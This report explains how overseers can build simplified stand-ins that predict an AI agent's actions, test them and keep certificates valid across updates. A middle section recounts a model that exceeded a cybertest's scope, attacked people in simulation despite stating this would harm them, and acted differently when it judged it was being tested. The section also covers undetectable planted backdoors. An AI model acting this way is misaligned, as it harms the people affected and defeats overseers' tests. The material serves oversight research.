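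The predictors had partly learned to recognise which model produced a run. When two models attempted the same issue, the predictors ranked the two runs correctly about 68% of the time if the generally weaker model failed, but only 42% of the time if the stronger one failed, which is worse than guessing.

There is still variation between individual runs to predict. In a pilot with older Llama models, Shi and Assunção attributed 53% of the variation in outcomes to issue difficulty and 42% to differences between runs of the same model on the same issue.

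Knowing which tasks are hard helps an operator decide what to give an agent, but not whether to stop a run in progress. PredictaBoard's predictably valid regions also serve the first purpose. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues estimated that stopping runs early would let an agent solve more tasks on a fixed budget only if the same-task AUROC reached about 0.84 to 0.93, while early monitors scored 0.50 to 0.55.

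Overseers should test a stand-in in the same way. They should run the agent several times on each task, keep the tasks on which it did different things, and check whether the stand-in predicts which run went which way. If the agent takes one of two actions with probability q, then r runs will show both actions with probability

1 − qʳ − (1 − q)ʳ.

For q = 90%, this is 41% with five runs and 65% with ten. The test therefore needs many runs to be informative about an agent that nearly always does the same thing on a task.

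### New framings and new domains

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested a very simple stand-in for a language model on situations quite unlike those used to fit it. The stand-in summarises each case in a single number z between 0 and 1, the language model's degree of belief that some statement is true. The cases involved judging whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf is the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment gives the higher result.

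For each case, Smolin and Wilder asked the model 16 questions. Some asked how likely the statement was, and others asked for a decision. They put the same decision in different framings. A model might have to act if the probability is above 33%, or if missing a true case costs twice as much as a false alarm, or if a bet pays two to one. All three imply the same threshold τ of one third. The stand-in then predicts

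logit P(model acts) = α + β (logit z − logit τ),

where logit p is the logarithm of p / (1 − p), and α and β are the same for every framing. Suppose α = 0, β = 3 and z = 0.30. The predicted probability that the model acts is 83% for a threshold of 20% and 39% for a threshold of one third.

For the most capable models, the stand-in worked well even on a framing or domain that Smolin and Wilder had left out when fitting it, or on both at once. AUROC was close to 1, and the predictions explained roughly 60% to 80% of the variation in decisions. Weaker models were much harder to predict in new settings, partly because they often acted only at a higher probability when the decision was framed as a bet.

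This is encouraging evidence that a stand-in for a capable model can extrapolate, but an overseer still has to query the model, because z comes from the model's own answers to other questions about the same case. For the best models, a single stated probability gave over 90% of the predictive performance of all the other answers combined, so one question is nearly enough.

An agent's answer also depends on the reasoning it writes first. Smolin and Wilder had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, reason about each case several times, then asked for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in answers to the same case came from differences in the reasoning. That text is part of the agent's state by the time it acts, and a simplified model that takes only the case as input will miss its effect.

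### Answers and actions under test

Smolin and Wilder's models faced one-off decisions, with all the information in the question. On longer tasks, what a model says it would do can be a poor guide to what it does. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, found this after an incident in July 2026, when it was testing the cybersecurity skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted but calls the incident serious.

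AISI's researchers then recreated the situation in simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model often attacked people in situations where it said, when asked directly, that doing so would harm real people. It also reports similar results for models from other companies.

A simplified model built from the language model's answers to direct questions would have predicted restraint in many of these situations. Such answers can help identify which states to test, but only the agent's behavior during a task counts as a test result.

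Järviniemi and colleagues also found that the model often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were part of a simulation. If an agent acts differently when it thinks it is being tested, that judgement is part of its state and can differ systematically between testing and real use.

Suppose an agent follows one rule when it believes it is being tested and another when it doesn't, and the two rules lead to different actions in 30% of states. It believes it is being tested in 98% of test states but only 10% of real ones. A simplified model that copies the first rule perfectly is wrong in 2% × 30% = 0.6% of test states and 90% × 30% = 27% of real ones. Adding more test states would only make the estimate of the 0.6% more precise.

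Reweighting the test states could correct for this if the overseer knew what the agent believed in each one. The agent's written reasoning doesn't reliably show what it believes, and Järviniemi and colleagues warn that invalid justifications could make monitoring harder. They recommend treating undesired behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Overseers should likewise count such runs in the stand-in's error rate instead of discarding them as unrealistic. Overseers can also draw test states from records of real use, although the agent may still recognise a replay as a test.

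Testing also has a theoretical limit. Goldwasser and others proved in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a model can plant behaviour that no efficient test will find.

### When a certificate lapses

Changing an agent's model version or harness voids its certificate. New instructions or a new note in memory leave the policy the same but change its state, so the certificate still applies if the region it covers includes the new state.

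| Change to the refund agent | Effect on the certificate |
|---|---|
| The provider updates the model | Lapses, because the policy is new |
| The harness summarises old messages instead of dropping them | Lapses, because the policy is new |
| The shop edits the instructions | Lapses, unless the tests covered the new wording |
| The agent saves a note about a customer | Doesn't apply to that customer's requests if the region excludes such notes |
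| The order database returns a table instead of a list | Lapses, unless the tests covered both formats |
| The agent gains a tool for issuing vouchers | Lapses, because the stand-in can't predict a voucher |

Ending a certificate over a minor edit to the instructions is reasonable, because irrelevant text changed GPT's action probabilities more, on average, than switching between a summary and a histogram did. The overseer shouldn't assume that an edit is harmless without testing it. Memory needs a check at every step, because what the agent writes there can take it outside the certified region even if nobody updates anything.

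A provider can also change a model without changing its name. Ezaki and colleagues queried Claude in July and again in September under the same name, and note that they can't rule out a change in between. A certificate for a model that runs on someone else's servers therefore needs an expiry date or regular checks.

One simple way to check whether an update has changed the agent is to rerun it on a stored random sample of states and compare its actions with the earlier ones. If the update changes the agent's action in 5% of states, a sample of 59 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. Random sampling of the language model's output can change an action even without an update, so the overseer should first measure how much the answers vary between repeats. If the check finds no change, that is a reason to keep using the certificate for now. Renewing a claim of "below 1% error" after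 a known update requires 299 fresh states with no disagreement between the simplified model and the agent.

Fujikawa and colleagues offer a way to estimate how much an agent has changed without running it on any new tasks. The overseer takes recorded runs and computes the probability that each version of the agent would have given to every recorded action. For step t, let

dₜ = log (probability under the old version / probability under the new version).

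The squared distance between the versions is the average of (dₜ − average d)² over all recorded steps. Subtracting the average removes any general difference in confidence. If the new version is half as likely to take one of three recorded actions and equally likely to take the other two, the squared distance is 0.11.

Fujikawa and colleagues used recorded runs of a text-based game about household chores to estimate how differently eight language models behave. They then ran the models to measure the actual differences. The estimates and measurements ranked the 28 pairs of models in nearly the same order (rank correlation 0.95), but the estimates were typically 7.5 times too high. Their theoretical guarantee covers only agents that already behave alike, and its error grows with the length of the run.

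An overseer could use this method to identify which of several updates changed the agent most and test that one first. But the estimates are too rough to show that a new version stays within a certificate's tolerance. The method also requires the probabilities of the recorded actions, which a provider may not reveal.
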